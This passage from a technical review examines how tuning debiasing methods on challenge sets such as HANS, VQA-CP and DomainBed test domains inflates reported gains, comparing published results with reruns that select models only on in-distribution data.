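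Utama and colleagues presented it as an advantage that their confidence regularization "does not require hyperparameters", because most out-of-distribution datasets have no development set to tune on. The method raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% over five runs without lowering accuracy on MNLI. Developing a method without hyperparameters still involves choices, though. They had to choose a learning rate and design a bias-only model for word overlap, and their ablation compares design variants by HANS accuracy (64.4% and 65.3% for two partial versions of the method). Nothing suggests that they used these scores to choose the design.

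Their comparison with learned-mixin also relies on a value that an earlier paper had tuned on the test set, although they did no such tuning themselves. They said they could not tune the method's penalty weight, so they used the "default" of 0.03 for MNLI, which Clark and colleagues had chosen on HANS.

Learned-mixin+H gained 3.75 points over standard BERT in the original paper and 3.8 in this accidental replication, so a lucky seed probably doesn't explain the original gain. The replication is not evidence for or against bias-specific fit, which would produce a similar gain again because the weight and challenge set were unchanged.

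He et al. selected their models on MNLI's own development sets and trained them with a version of product of experts. Using the bias-only model with hand-made overlap features, they raised BERT's F1 score on HANS's non-entailed pairs from 8 to 71 where the hypothesis reorders words from the premise, from 0.4 to 41 where it copies a continuous stretch, and from 12 to 61 where it copies a clause. A model can therefore improve greatly on HANS even when it is selected on in-distribution data. But the researchers already knew the bias here and supplied information about it through the features.

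Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. In their main experiments they fixed $\gamma$ at 2 and avoided tuning it. They then noted that Clark and colleagues had selected on the test set and, "to provide a fair comparison", also tried $\gamma$ at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for HANS and reported the best:

| | MNLI | HANS | Gain on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.5% | 61.9% | |
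| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 84.0% | 69.3% | +7.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, best of five ($\gamma = 3$) | 82.8% | 72.0% | +10.1 |

Choosing on the test set increased the gain by 2.7 points, or more than a third. If all five settings were equally good and each score were an average over four runs with a spread of 1.4 points, the formula from the previous section would predict about 0.8 points of inflation from noise. So most of the extra 2.7 points is probably a real improvement on HANS, but the experiment did not test whether $\gamma = 3$ would also beat $\gamma = 2$ on a new bias. MNLI accuracy was 1.2 points lower at $\gamma = 3$ than at $\gamma = 2$, so a team selecting on MNLI would have preferred $\gamma = 2$, and standard training to either.

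They tuned more widely when they moved on to other language inference datasets. They argued that the amount of debiasing has to be adjusted to each dataset because the datasets contain different amounts of the training data's bias. For each one, they chose the debiasing strength on the development set and reported results on the test set. This avoids reusing test items, but in tuning this way they conceded that the best strength depends on the target dataset.

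### HANS scores depend heavily on the seed

Differences of two or three points on HANS need to be interpreted with care. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen found that models with similar test set performance varied widely in how well they generalized. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2020 that out-of-distribution results for fine-tuned BERT were also unstable. Later papers cite this instability as their reason for averaging over several runs.

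Sanh and colleagues' own results show the same thing. Across their six runs, standard BERT's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on MNLI and 0.6 on the entailed half of HANS, but 6.2 on the non-entailed half. Nearly all the variation comes from the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, which are the pairs on which debiasing is meant to improve accuracy.

The average for standard BERT also differs between papers. It is 61.1% in *Mind the Trade-off*, 61.9% for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 62.4% for Clark and colleagues and for Sanh and colleagues, and 55.2% for Honda and colleagues. The seven-point gap between the highest and lowest averages is about as large as a typical debiasing gain. A method that scores 63% would therefore show a gain of 0.6 points over the highest baseline but 7.8 points over the lowest.

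Even gains over a paper's own baseline are uncertain. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 4.2 points across seeds, as standard BERT did for Honda and colleagues, the difference between their five-run averages has a standard error of 2.7 points. A gain would have to exceed five points for us to be reasonably sure that one method is better. Averaging prevents a paper from reporting only its luckiest seed, but a team can still choose settings by their average scores on HANS.

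### Methods for biases nobody has named

All the methods above need someone to say what the bias is. Other methods try to find biased examples automatically, on the theory that a weak or barely trained model will learn shortcuts first because they are easy.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested the theory with an artificial bias. They added a code for a label to 30% of the MNLI examples, and made the code agree with the true label in 60% to 90% of those. Early in training, BERT reached nearly 100% accuracy on a test set where the code was always right and nearly 0% on one where it was always wrong. A briefly trained copy of BERT could therefore replace the hand-made bias-only model.

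How briefly to train it is a hyperparameter, and they chose it without a challenge set. They tried every combination of one to five epochs (passes through the data) and 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 examples, and looked for a shallow model that met two criteria:

- Its accuracy on the remaining training examples, which it had not seen, is about 60% to 70%.
- More than 90% of its predictions have a confidence above 0.9.

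The criteria led to 2,000 examples and three epochs for MNLI, and to 500 examples and four epochs for Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The criteria came from the experiment with the artificial bias, so the method was set up on one bias and tested on others.

To check that the shallow model was stable, they trained ten copies on MNLI. One failed to learn. The others reached 61% to 65% accuracy, and did much better on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer (79% to 85%) than on pairs where it doesn't (56% to 59%). They acknowledged that this check used knowledge of the biases, which might seem to conflict with the project's focus on unknown biases, but they used that knowledge to validate the model, not to tune it.

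The existing methods worked about as well on HANS with the shallow model as with a model hand-made for the known bias. Reweighting reached 68.6% with the shallow model and 69.2% with the hand-made one, and confidence regularization reached 67.7% and 69.1%. But the shallow model flags many examples, so the main model loses a lot of training signal. To restore some of it, Utama and colleagues added annealing, which raises the shallow model's probabilities to a power and then rescales them. The power falls steadily from 1 at the start of training to a minimum $a$ at the end. At $a = 0$, the final steps are ordinary training. They used $a = 0.8$ on all three of their tasks.

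The sources disagree about how Utama and colleagues chose 0.8 for the annealing value $a$. Honda and colleagues say that it "was tuned on OOD tests", meaning out-of-distribution test sets. Utama and colleagues say that they tuned their settings using only training data and "no information about the challenging sets". Their two criteria set the number of examples and epochs, but they give no rule for choosing $a$. They recommend 0.6 or 0.8 based on a sweep of $a$ from 1 to 0 on PAWS, a challenge set for QQP made of question pairs with nearly the same words. But they present the sweep as a later analysis and say that 0.8 may not be the best value for every task. If they chose 0.8 before the sweep, their claim to have used only training data is accurate. Either way, using the same round number for three tasks leaves little room for fitting to any single test.

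Sanh and colleagues made their weak model small instead of briefly trained. They took a version of BERT with about 4 million parameters, against 110 million for the main model, trained it on all of MNLI and put it into a product of experts. The small model answered "entailment" to almost everything in HANS, as hoped. These are their results, with standard deviations over six runs:

| | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS average |
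|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 98.1 ± 0.6 | 26.7 ± 6.2 | 62.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 ± 0.4 | 81.1 ± 8.1 | 56.4 ± 5.9 | 68.8 |
| Product of experts plus standard loss | 83.3 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.8 | 41.4 ± 8.3 | 67.9 |

The product of experts gains 30 points on the non-entailed HANS pairs and loses 17 on the entailed ones. Adding the standard loss with a weight of 0.3 shrinks both changes. The HANS average hardly differs between the two versions, so a team looking only at that average would have little reason to prefer either, while a team looking at MNLI would prefer the version with the added loss.

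The size of the weak model strongly affects the results. As Sanh and colleagues made it larger, the main model's score on the non-entailed pairs in HANS rose at first, while its MNLI accuracy dropped slightly. With a weak model of 41 million parameters, the main model learned the opposite shortcut and got 97% of the non-entailed pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI. This failure is visible in HANS because the set is balanced between the two kinds of pairs. On a challenge set made only of non-entailed pairs, the same model would have scored well.

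Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, replaced the fixed weak model with a small auxiliary network trained alongside BERT. The network weights the examples to make BERT's total loss as large as possible, so BERT has to improve on the examples it finds hardest. This raised HANS accuracy from 62.6% to 72.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 over five runs.

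The method needs settings too, including how long to train BERT normally before the auxiliary network starts. Korakakis and Vlachos used three epochs, and their plot shows that HANS accuracy is high at two and three epochs and lower on either side. They don't say in the main text which data they used to choose three. It may have been a sensible first guess, but readers can't tell whether it was chosen by looking at the plot. Korakakis and Vlachos point out that the shortcuts in their datasets are well known, and that further tests are needed to show whether the method works on other shortcuts.

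### Rerunning the methods without the challenge sets

In 2024, Honda and colleagues reran several of these methods under a stricter rule. They used the original code and, for every method, kept the epoch with the best score on the in-distribution development set. They also used that set to choose the annealing value for confidence regularization. All other settings stayed at their published values.

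The methods are all meant to work without prior knowledge of the bias. JTT gives extra weight to the training examples that an earlier model got wrong. RISK treats shortcuts as redundant features and tries to compress them away. EIIL infers groups of examples that share a shortcut and looks for a classifier that is optimal in every group at once. The figures below are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

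| | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 55.2 ± 4.2 | 91.5 ± 0.1 | 36.7 ± 3.1 |
| JTT | 80.7 ± 0.3 | 57.3 ± 2.2 | 89.4 ± 0.2 | 36.0 ± 0.6 |
| RISK | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 56.3 ± 4.2 | 90.5 ± 0.1 | 34.8 ± 3.2 |
| EIIL | 83.9 ± 0.2 | 61.5 ± 2.4 | 91.1 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 0.6 |
| Annealed confidence regularization | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 63.7 ± 2.4 | 90.5 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 1.7 |

JTT and RISK scored within about one standard error of standard BERT on HANS, so they may not have helped at all. EIIL gained 6.3 points and annealed confidence regularization gained 8.5, both about three standard errors or more. On PAWS, none of the four methods beat standard BERT, and two were more than five points worse. Success on HANS did not carry over to PAWS under this rule, although both target word overlap, on different tasks.

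Honda and colleagues conclude that these methods don't improve out-of-distribution performance much when tuned only on in-distribution data. That seems right for PAWS, but less so for HANS. Annealed confidence regularization scored 63.7% on HANS when rerun without tuning on it, down from the published 67.1%, but the baseline dropped further, so the gain over the baseline rose from 5.6 points to 8.5. If tuning on HANS had produced the original gain, removing that tuning should have reduced it.

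PAWS is a different story, and the published results allow a closer comparison than it might seem. Utama and colleagues reported a separate F1 score for each class, while Honda and colleagues reported accuracy. With two classes, though, one can be converted into the other. If a model makes $E$ errors in total and gets $C$ examples of a class right, that class's F1 score is $F = 2C/(2C+E)$, so

$$\frac{C}{E} = \frac{F}{2(1-F)}$$

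Adding this ratio for the two classes gives the number of right answers per error, which determines the accuracy. The published F1 scores for standard BERT, 48.7 and 17.6, correspond to an accuracy of about 36.8%, close to the 36.7% in the rerun. The scores for annealed confidence regularization, 48.8 and 28.7, correspond to about 40.4%. Both conversions are approximate because the published scores are averages over runs. The published gain of roughly 3.6 points became a loss of 5.7 in the rerun, and neither the metric nor the baseline can explain the change.

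The annealing value is the most obvious possible explanation, because Honda and colleagues deliberately chose it differently. Under the validation dilemma, in-distribution selection should favour weaker debiasing. In the published PAWS sweep, which used reweighting, weaker debiasing brought scores back to around the baseline but not below it. Something else therefore probably differs between the two sets of runs as well, perhaps the examples that the shallow model happened to be trained on.

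The reruns have other limitations. Most of the hyperparameters kept their published values, and if the original teams chose any of those using challenge sets, that would still inflate the older methods' scores. But the published values may also suit these datasets badly, and retuning on MNLI or QQP might have helped. Honda and colleagues were also comparing the older methods with a new one of their own, which they did tune for each dataset.

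Under the same rule, their method scored 67.2% on HANS and 55.7% on PAWS, gains of 12 and 19 points. It gives BERT several output layers, called experts, and penalises the model for sending different inputs to the same expert, in the hope that the experts will rely on different features. At test time, a pessimistic rule takes the lowest probability that any expert gives each label and picks the label for which this is highest.

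Honda and colleagues chose the number of experts and the penalty's weight by minimising the sum of the classification loss and the penalty on in-distribution data. The chosen values also did best on HANS. MNLI accuracy could not have guided the choice, because it stayed between 84.1% and 84.5% across settings, while HANS accuracy with the pessimistic rule ranged from 58% to 67%. In-distribution data may therefore contain useful signals other than accuracy.

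Selecting by in-distribution accuracy would still have ruled out the pessimistic rule itself, which lowers that accuracy by 3.4 points on MNLI and 7.6 on QQP. Honda and colleagues use the rule because they expect a distribution shift, and they suggest using it only when the experts' behaviour indicates one.

### The comparison that is missing

The gains on HANS can now go side by side, each measured against the same paper's standard BERT:

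| Method | Source | How the debiasing settings were chosen | Gain on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned-mixin+H | Clark and colleagues | On HANS | 3.8 |
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | Nothing to tune | 6.8 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | One value for all the main experiments | 7.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | On HANS | 10.1 |
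| Confidence regularization, known bias | Utama and colleagues | Nothing to tune | 8.0 |
| Annealed confidence regularization, unknown bias | Utama and colleagues | On training data (disputed) | 5.6 |
| The same, rerun | Honda and colleagues | Annealing value on MNLI, the rest as published | 8.5 |
| Product of experts with a small model | Sanh and colleagues | Not stated in the main text | 6.3 |
| Minimax training | Korakakis and Vlachos | Not stated in the main text | 10.2 |

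Gains that involved tuning on HANS are not consistently larger than the others. They include the smallest in the table and one close to the largest. But the results also differ in method, code, baseline and number of runs, and these differences could easily hide an effect of two or three points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found an effect of about that size when they held most of those things constant.

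A controlled comparison would change only the data used for selection. A team would train one method at a range of settings with several seeds each, then pick a setting from those models twice, once by MNLI accuracy and once by HANS accuracy. It would then test both choices on new HANS-like pairs and on an unseen bias. None of these papers does this. The two focal loss results come closest, since they share a method, a baseline and a codebase, but they compare tuning on HANS with using a fixed value. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also plotted accuracy against $\gamma$ on a hard subset of SNLI, an older language inference dataset. But they had trained those models on SNLI to resist the bias that the subset targets, so the plot does not show how a value chosen on HANS would do on an unseen bias.

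## Can tuning on one broken bias reward the wrong strategy?

It can, and the clearest case is VQA-CP, the visual question answering benchmark. Answers that are common in its training data are rare in its test data, and vice versa, so a model can score well by learning the usual answer to a question and then avoiding it. Such a model has reversed the bias instead of removing it, and test accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened.

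### How VQA-CP turns the answers around

VQA-CP reuses the images and questions of an ordinary benchmark, VQA v2. Many of these questions are easy to guess without the image. For example, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes". To build VQA-CP, researchers sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped the questions of each type by answer, and randomly assigned each group to training or test. If the "yes" group goes into training, mostly "no" remains for the test. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives the example of bananas, which might be yellow 80% of the time in training but only 20% of the time in the test.

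*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* identifies three faults in how researchers used the benchmark:

- Most methods relied on its construction. They discouraged answers that were common for a question type in training, which are the answers that are rare in the test.
- Almost all researchers used the test set for model selection.
- They usually checked in-distribution accuracy on a different model, which they had retrained on VQA v2.

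An invented example shows why selecting on this test set favours reversal. Suppose a model can read the answer from the image for 40% of yes/no questions and has to guess the rest. For one type of question, the answer is "yes" 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

| How the model guesses | Held-out training data | Shifted test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 94% | 46% | 70% |
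| "Yes" half the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always "no" | 46% | 94% | 70% |

All three versions read images equally well. Debiasing is supposed to produce the second version, whose guesses ignore the training pattern, but it scores 24 points lower on the shifted test than the version that reverses the pattern. Reversing the pattern would gain nothing on a balanced test. A length challenge set in which the better response is always the shorter one has the same weakness as VQA-CP, because a reward model that always prefers the shorter response would score 100%.

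### Guessing without the image

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* tests an extreme form of reversal, a method that guesses answers without using the image. For each question type, it counts how often each answer occurs in training, then picks answers at random with probabilities proportional to the inverse of those counts. On the test set it got 83.25% of yes/no questions and 49.30% of number questions right, compared with 72.78% and 31.12% for the best published results in the paper's comparison. On "other" questions, which have over a thousand possible answers, it scored 0.02%.

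Another trick was to train a model normally and then block its top-ranked answer at test time. This raised test accuracy from 42.98% to 82.44% on yes/no questions and from 38.82% to 40.61% overall. On held-out training data, overall accuracy fell from 64.73% to 30.90%. A team that looked only at the test score would prefer this method to standard training, even though nobody would want to use the resulting model.

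### Tuning a regulariser on the test set

Tuning can lead researchers towards a model like that, even though few would build one deliberately. The simple regulariser from the earlier sweep shows the model each training question a second time with an image from another question, and penalises it for giving the correct answer a high probability. The rationale is that the random image provides no evidence for that answer. But the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of the correct answer raises that of other answers, which for a yes/no question means mainly the opposite answer.

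Splitting the sweep by question type shows where the improvement came from:

| | No regulariser | Strength 5 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, all questions | 38.82% | 51.15% | 55.37% |
| Test, yes/no | 42.98% | 75.06% | 83.89% |
| Test, number | 12.18% | 24.30% | 41.60% |
| Test, other | 43.95% | 45.99% | 44.20% |
| Held-out training data, all questions | 64.73% | 59.28% | 54.24% |

At strength 12, the best setting for overall test accuracy, the model did about as well on yes/no questions as the guesser that never sees the image. On "other" questions it gained only a quarter of a point over standard training, compared with two points at strength 5.

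Mild regularisation may still bring a real benefit. In a model trained and tested only on "other" questions, a regularisation strength of 2 raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.85% and lowered held-out accuracy from 59.14% to 57.52%. Reversal is unlikely to explain this gain, because ruling out one answer among a thousand barely helps. At strength 12, most of the gain disappeared. A team that tuned on overall accuracy would therefore miss the settings that seem most useful.

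The entropy penalty in learned-mixin+H, whose weight Clark and colleagues chose on the test set, raised VQA-CP accuracy by about three points. Most of this gain came from number questions, where accuracy rose from 14.61% to 31.12%. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points on "other" questions and hardly changed on yes/no questions.

### Why retraining hid the cost

VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A model retrained on it has little bias to reverse, and the regulariser does much less harm. At strength 12, the regulariser lowered accuracy from 59.93% to 57.24%, a loss of 2.7 points, compared with 10.5 points on held-out VQA-CP data.

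The contrast is sharper for yes/no questions, where the loss was 1.1 points after retraining and 15.2 points on held-out VQA-CP data. Researchers who followed the usual practice would have concluded that their method barely reduced in-distribution accuracy, but they would have measured this on a model that behaved differently from the one with the high test score. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends holding out 8,000 training questions and testing the same model on both distributions.

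### The same settings on other shortcuts

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, checked whether success on VQA-CP carries over to other biases. They built nine test sets, each from questions whose answers are rare in a different way: for that type of question, for a keyword in it, for an object in the image, or for some combination of these. They kept the training data's natural pattern of answers, so the test answers are not an artificial inverse of the training answers.

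One of the methods they tested, LPF, reduces how much the model learns from questions with common answers, and its strength is adjustable. They retrained it on the new benchmark at two strengths:

| | VQA-CP test | Average of the nine tests | New benchmark, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 41.57% | 46.80% | 65.20% |
| LPF, strength 1 | 52.07% | 45.03% | 62.73% |
| LPF, strength 5 | 55.67% | 43.31% | 54.72% |

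A team tuning on VQA-CP would choose strength 5 and report a gain of 14 points. On the nine other tests, that setting does 3.5 points worse than standard training and also worse than strength 1, which is an example of bias-specific fit in real data.

Strength 5 also came last on the test set built around question types, the bias that VQA-CP targets. Standard training scored 32.43% there, strength 1 scored 29.92% and strength 5 scored 28.51%. This suggests the large gain on VQA-CP depended more on the reversed answers than on resistance to the bias. But VQA-CP's training data are also more skewed, so a strength that suits them may be too much for a milder bias.

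The choice between kinds of model can go wrong in the same way. On VQA-CP, learned-mixin+H scored 52.01% and LXMERT, a model pre-trained on a large collection of images and text, scored 47.19%. LXMERT scored higher on all nine other tests, averaging 53.70% against 45.85%.

### Does language inference show the same pattern?

HANS is less vulnerable to reversal than VQA-CP because it is balanced between entailed and non-entailed pairs. But it covers a narrow range of sentences, so a method could score better on it while getting worse elsewhere.

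To look for this, Utama and colleagues took their BERT models trained on MNLI and tested them on four other language inference datasets. SICK and SciTail contain image captions and science questions, RTE is an older collection of entailment problems, and the GLUE diagnostic set covers many linguistic phenomena. One model used confidence regularization aimed at word overlap. The others used it with the shallow model described earlier, which has no named target. The table shows each model's accuracy:

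| | Standard BERT | Aimed at word overlap | No named target | No named target, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2% | 56.4% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| RTE | 63.6% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 64.2% |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6% | 58.0% | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| SciTail | 65.4% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

The targeted model lost accuracy on RTE and the diagnostic set, while the untargeted models improved on all four datasets. Utama and colleagues conclude that addressing several biases at once gives better overall robustness. The results fit that conclusion, but the losses are about half a point, and the table doesn't show how much results vary across seeds. The targeted model also improved slightly on average and did best of all on SciTail.

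*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports larger losses. A product of experts aimed at word overlap raised HANS accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%, but lowered scores on five of six other adversarial tests by 0.5 to 3.8 points. On the four datasets that Utama and colleagues used, the average fell from 58.0 to 56.6. The difference in methods may explain the difference in results, because a product of experts learns little from examples that the shortcut solves, while confidence regularization keeps them at full weight.

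Fixing a different bias could also lower HANS accuracy. Debiasing against sentence length reduced it to 59.5% with a product of experts and to 56.9% with reweighting. This conflict between biases can be avoided, since an ensemble of three reweighted models, each debiased against a different shortcut, reached 72.5% on HANS with no loss on the four general datasets.

### What HANS doesn't measure

Every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so it doesn't test pairs with little overlap. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) found the opposite bias in those pairs. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", but models tend to reject such entailments because the sentences share so few words.

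A BERT model trained on MNLI was tested on SNLI pairs grouped by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. With complete overlap, it got 99.7% of entailed pairs right but only 13.3% of non-entailed pairs. When the overlap was above zero but below 20%, it got 55.5% of entailed pairs and 96.7% of non-entailed pairs right. The familiar bias towards "entailment" almost vanished once overlap fell to 80% to 99%, while the reverse bias, towards "non-entailment" at low overlap, extended over a much wider range.

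Three debiasing methods left this reverse bias roughly unchanged: training for longer, extra training on examples that a simple model keeps forgetting, and a product of experts with a small model. None of them requires knowing the bias in advance, so in principle they could have helped at both ends of the range. Standard BERT has the reverse bias too, so debiasing didn't create it, but a team that checked only HANS couldn't tell that it remained.

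Methods can also rank differently on HANS than on a broader test. Extra training on forgotten examples scored 73.8% on HANS, ahead of the product of experts at 66.9%. On WANLI, a dataset written partly by GPT-3 that has fewer artefacts than MNLI, the product of experts scored 71.6% and extra training on forgotten examples scored 59.0%. The product of experts had become much more likely to answer "not entailed" on HANS, and without a breakdown by label, it is hard to tell how much of its WANLI gain came from that shift.

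### What debiased models still encode

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether debiased models do better on HANS because they no longer encode word overlap. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal representation of a sentence pair to detect whether all the hypothesis words appeared in the premise. They measured how easily the classifier could do this with a compression score, where a higher value means the information is easier to extract.

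For models trained on MNLI, standard BERT had a compression score of 3.2, and every debiased model scored higher. Debiased focal loss with a small bias model raised the score to 4.8 and raised accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs with reordered words from 38.9% to 75.3%. Raising the debiasing strength $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 made overlap progressively easier to detect. Across all the datasets and biases studied, greater robustness was associated with easier detection in six of seven comparisons, though each comparison covered only six to eight models.

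This makes sense if a model has to recognise overlap to discount it. It also fits a less welcome strategy, in which the model detects overlap and leans towards "not entailed". The probe can't distinguish the two strategies, because it measures what information is present and not how the model uses it. Mendelson and Belinkov say that more accessible bias isn't necessarily bad. Two debiased models trained on SNLI were exceptions, improving on HANS although overlap was no easier to detect in them than in standard BERT.

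### Tuning on a bias and designing for it

These failures have two possible causes. A team may have chosen its settings using the challenge set, or it may have designed its method around the bias in that set. Designing around one bias can cause these failures even if nobody looks at a test score, so a method's failure on other biases doesn't prove model selection leakage.

To isolate the effect of selection, one can keep the method fixed and change only the data used to choose a model. Si and colleagues did this with SSL, a debiasing method that uses an auxiliary task to balance the training data. The figures are averages over their nine shifted test sets:

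| Data used for selection | Standard training | SSL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted test sets | 47.08% | 47.32% | +0.24 |
| Separate shifted validation sets | 46.96% | 47.22% | +0.26 |
| In-distribution validation set | 46.80% | 45.62% | −1.18 |

The choice of selection data turned a small gain into a loss. The gain was just as large when Si and colleagues used separate validation questions with the same shifts, so their explanation, overfitting to particular test questions by reusing the test set, can't account for it. The gain came from having examples of the shift at all, which helped SSL much more than it helped standard training. The effect is only 1.4 points, though, and the experiment doesn't include a new bias.

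The losses in language inference seem to come more from the methods' design than from tuning, because confidence regularization, reweighting and product of experts have no debiasing strength to tune.

Removing one shortcut can also make a model depend more on another, a problem that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists as an open challenge. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) demonstrated this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by planting two biases in each of six small datasets and debiasing BERT against only the first. They measured how often BERT's predictions followed each bias, where 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means complete reliance.

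In a task about what a pronoun refers to, reweighting cut the model's reliance on the targeted bias from 0.92 to 0.47, but reliance on the hidden bias rose from 0.73 to 1.00. Accuracy on examples with neither bias stayed at chance (about 50%), so the model had swapped one shortcut for another without learning the task. A challenge set for the targeted bias would have shown only the improvement. Reliance on the hidden bias rose in all six tasks with reweighting and with a product of experts, while with confidence regularization it rose in three and fell in three. The datasets are artificial, and real ones contain many more biases, but the result shows that a debiasing loss can by itself make a model switch from one bias to another.

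A drop on another test doesn't always mean that the model has adopted a worse strategy. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simple model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the score for the right answer:

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j\ \text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{misleading}} s_j$$

Here $s_{\text{core}}$ is the strength of the feature the task is about, and each $s_j$ is the strength of a shortcut. The model is right when $M$ is positive. Suppose the core feature has strength 3, the image background 4 and a watermark 2. If the background misleads but the watermark helps, $M = 3 + 2 - 4 = 1$ and the model is right. If training then removes the model's reliance on the watermark, $M = 3 - 4 = -1$ and the model is wrong. But when both shortcuts mislead, the same change raises $M$ from −3 to −1. Removing a shortcut can therefore hurt one group of examples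 while improving the worst case.

Alavi found this in photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. When the training images were edited so that the watermark no longer predicted the label, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading, but worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%. Every model came from the last training epoch, so selecting checkpoints on the test set can't explain the drop.

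A method designed for one bias can help more broadly if researchers tune it on varied data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, trained a small language inference model on SNLI with five debiasing methods, all aimed at clues in the hypothesis. They chose settings on held-out parts of 14 other datasets and tested on the rest of those datasets. All five methods raised average accuracy, from 49.4% to between 49.9% and 52.7%, although always giving each dataset's most common answer would score 47.1%. Accuracy on SNLI fell in every case, by up to 25 points. The gains show what debiasing can do when researchers have examples of the shifts they care about, because the validation and test data came from the same 14 datasets. The study would have had to leave some datasets out of tuning entirely to test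 whether the chosen settings work on an unfamiliar shift.

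## What did domain generalization studies find once selection rules were standardised?

Most of the apparent progress disappeared. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested standard training and eight specialised methods with the same networks, search budget and selection rules. Under any one rule, no method beat standard training by more than a point on average. Changing the rule moved scores by about two points on average, and by far more on the one dataset where a bias reverses between training and test.

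### Training on several sources, testing on another

In domain generalization, researchers train a model on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a source it has never seen. The benchmark PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: art, cartoons, photos and sketches. A model might train on the first three styles and be tested on sketches. TerraIncognita contains camera-trap photos of wild animals at four locations, and the model is tested on a location absent from training. The scenery is a possible bias here, since scenery that predicts the animal at one location may not predict it at another.

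The specialised methods use differences between training domains to find features that should carry over to new domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn features that let the same final classifier be the best one in every training domain. CORAL makes the mean and covariance of the features match across domains. Group DRO gives more weight to domains where the model makes larger errors. Each method has at least one setting that controls how strongly it is applied.

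Before 2020, domain generalization papers used different networks, datasets and selection rules. Some didn't say how they had chosen their hyperparameters, so readers could not rule out that they had used the test domain.

### DomainBed and its three rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software suite with seven image datasets, to run all the methods under the same conditions. It hides one domain at a time and tries 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and hidden domain. They then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include luck in the search as well as luck in training. This took 45,900 trained networks. DomainBed offers three ways to choose among the 20 settings:

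- **Training-domain validation** holds out 20% of each training domain, pools these examples and picks the model with the best accuracy on them. It assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a separate model without each training domain in turn, tests it on the missing domain and averages the results. The best setting is then used to train on all the training domains. This assumes that the training domains and the test domain are draws from one common distribution over domains, as if the new camera location were simply another draw from the same pool of locations.
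- **Oracle selection** picks the model with the best accuracy on 20% of the test domain. It needs no assumption about how the test relates to training, because it samples the test distribution directly.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider oracle selection an invalid way to benchmark a method, and they restricted it. They allow one query per hyperparameter setting, on the final checkpoint, which rules out stopping training when the test score peaks. They also use 20% of the test domain for selection and compute the final score on the other 80%. Luck on particular test images therefore can't explain a gain from oracle selection, although a lucky training run still can. In the earlier decomposition, the gain is mostly fit to the test distribution rather than selection on noise.

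They also argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem and requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

### What the comparison found

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. MMD, like CORAL, tries to match the distribution of features across domains.

| Selection rule | Standard training | Best specialised method | IRM |
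|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 69.2% |

The largest lead over standard training was 0.9 points. Selecting models with the oracle instead of training-domain validation raised every method's average by 1.8 to 3.2 points.

A paper could therefore report a sizeable gain for a method that barely improves on standard training. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, beat standard training by 0.1 points whether both used training-domain validation or both used the oracle. If a team tuned Mixup with the oracle but copied the standard-training score from a paper that used training-domain validation, it would report a gain of 2.0 points.

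The oracle's effect also varied across datasets, which the average doesn't show. Standard training gained 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and 5.5 on TerraIncognita, but its change on the other five datasets was between −0.4 and +1.4 points.

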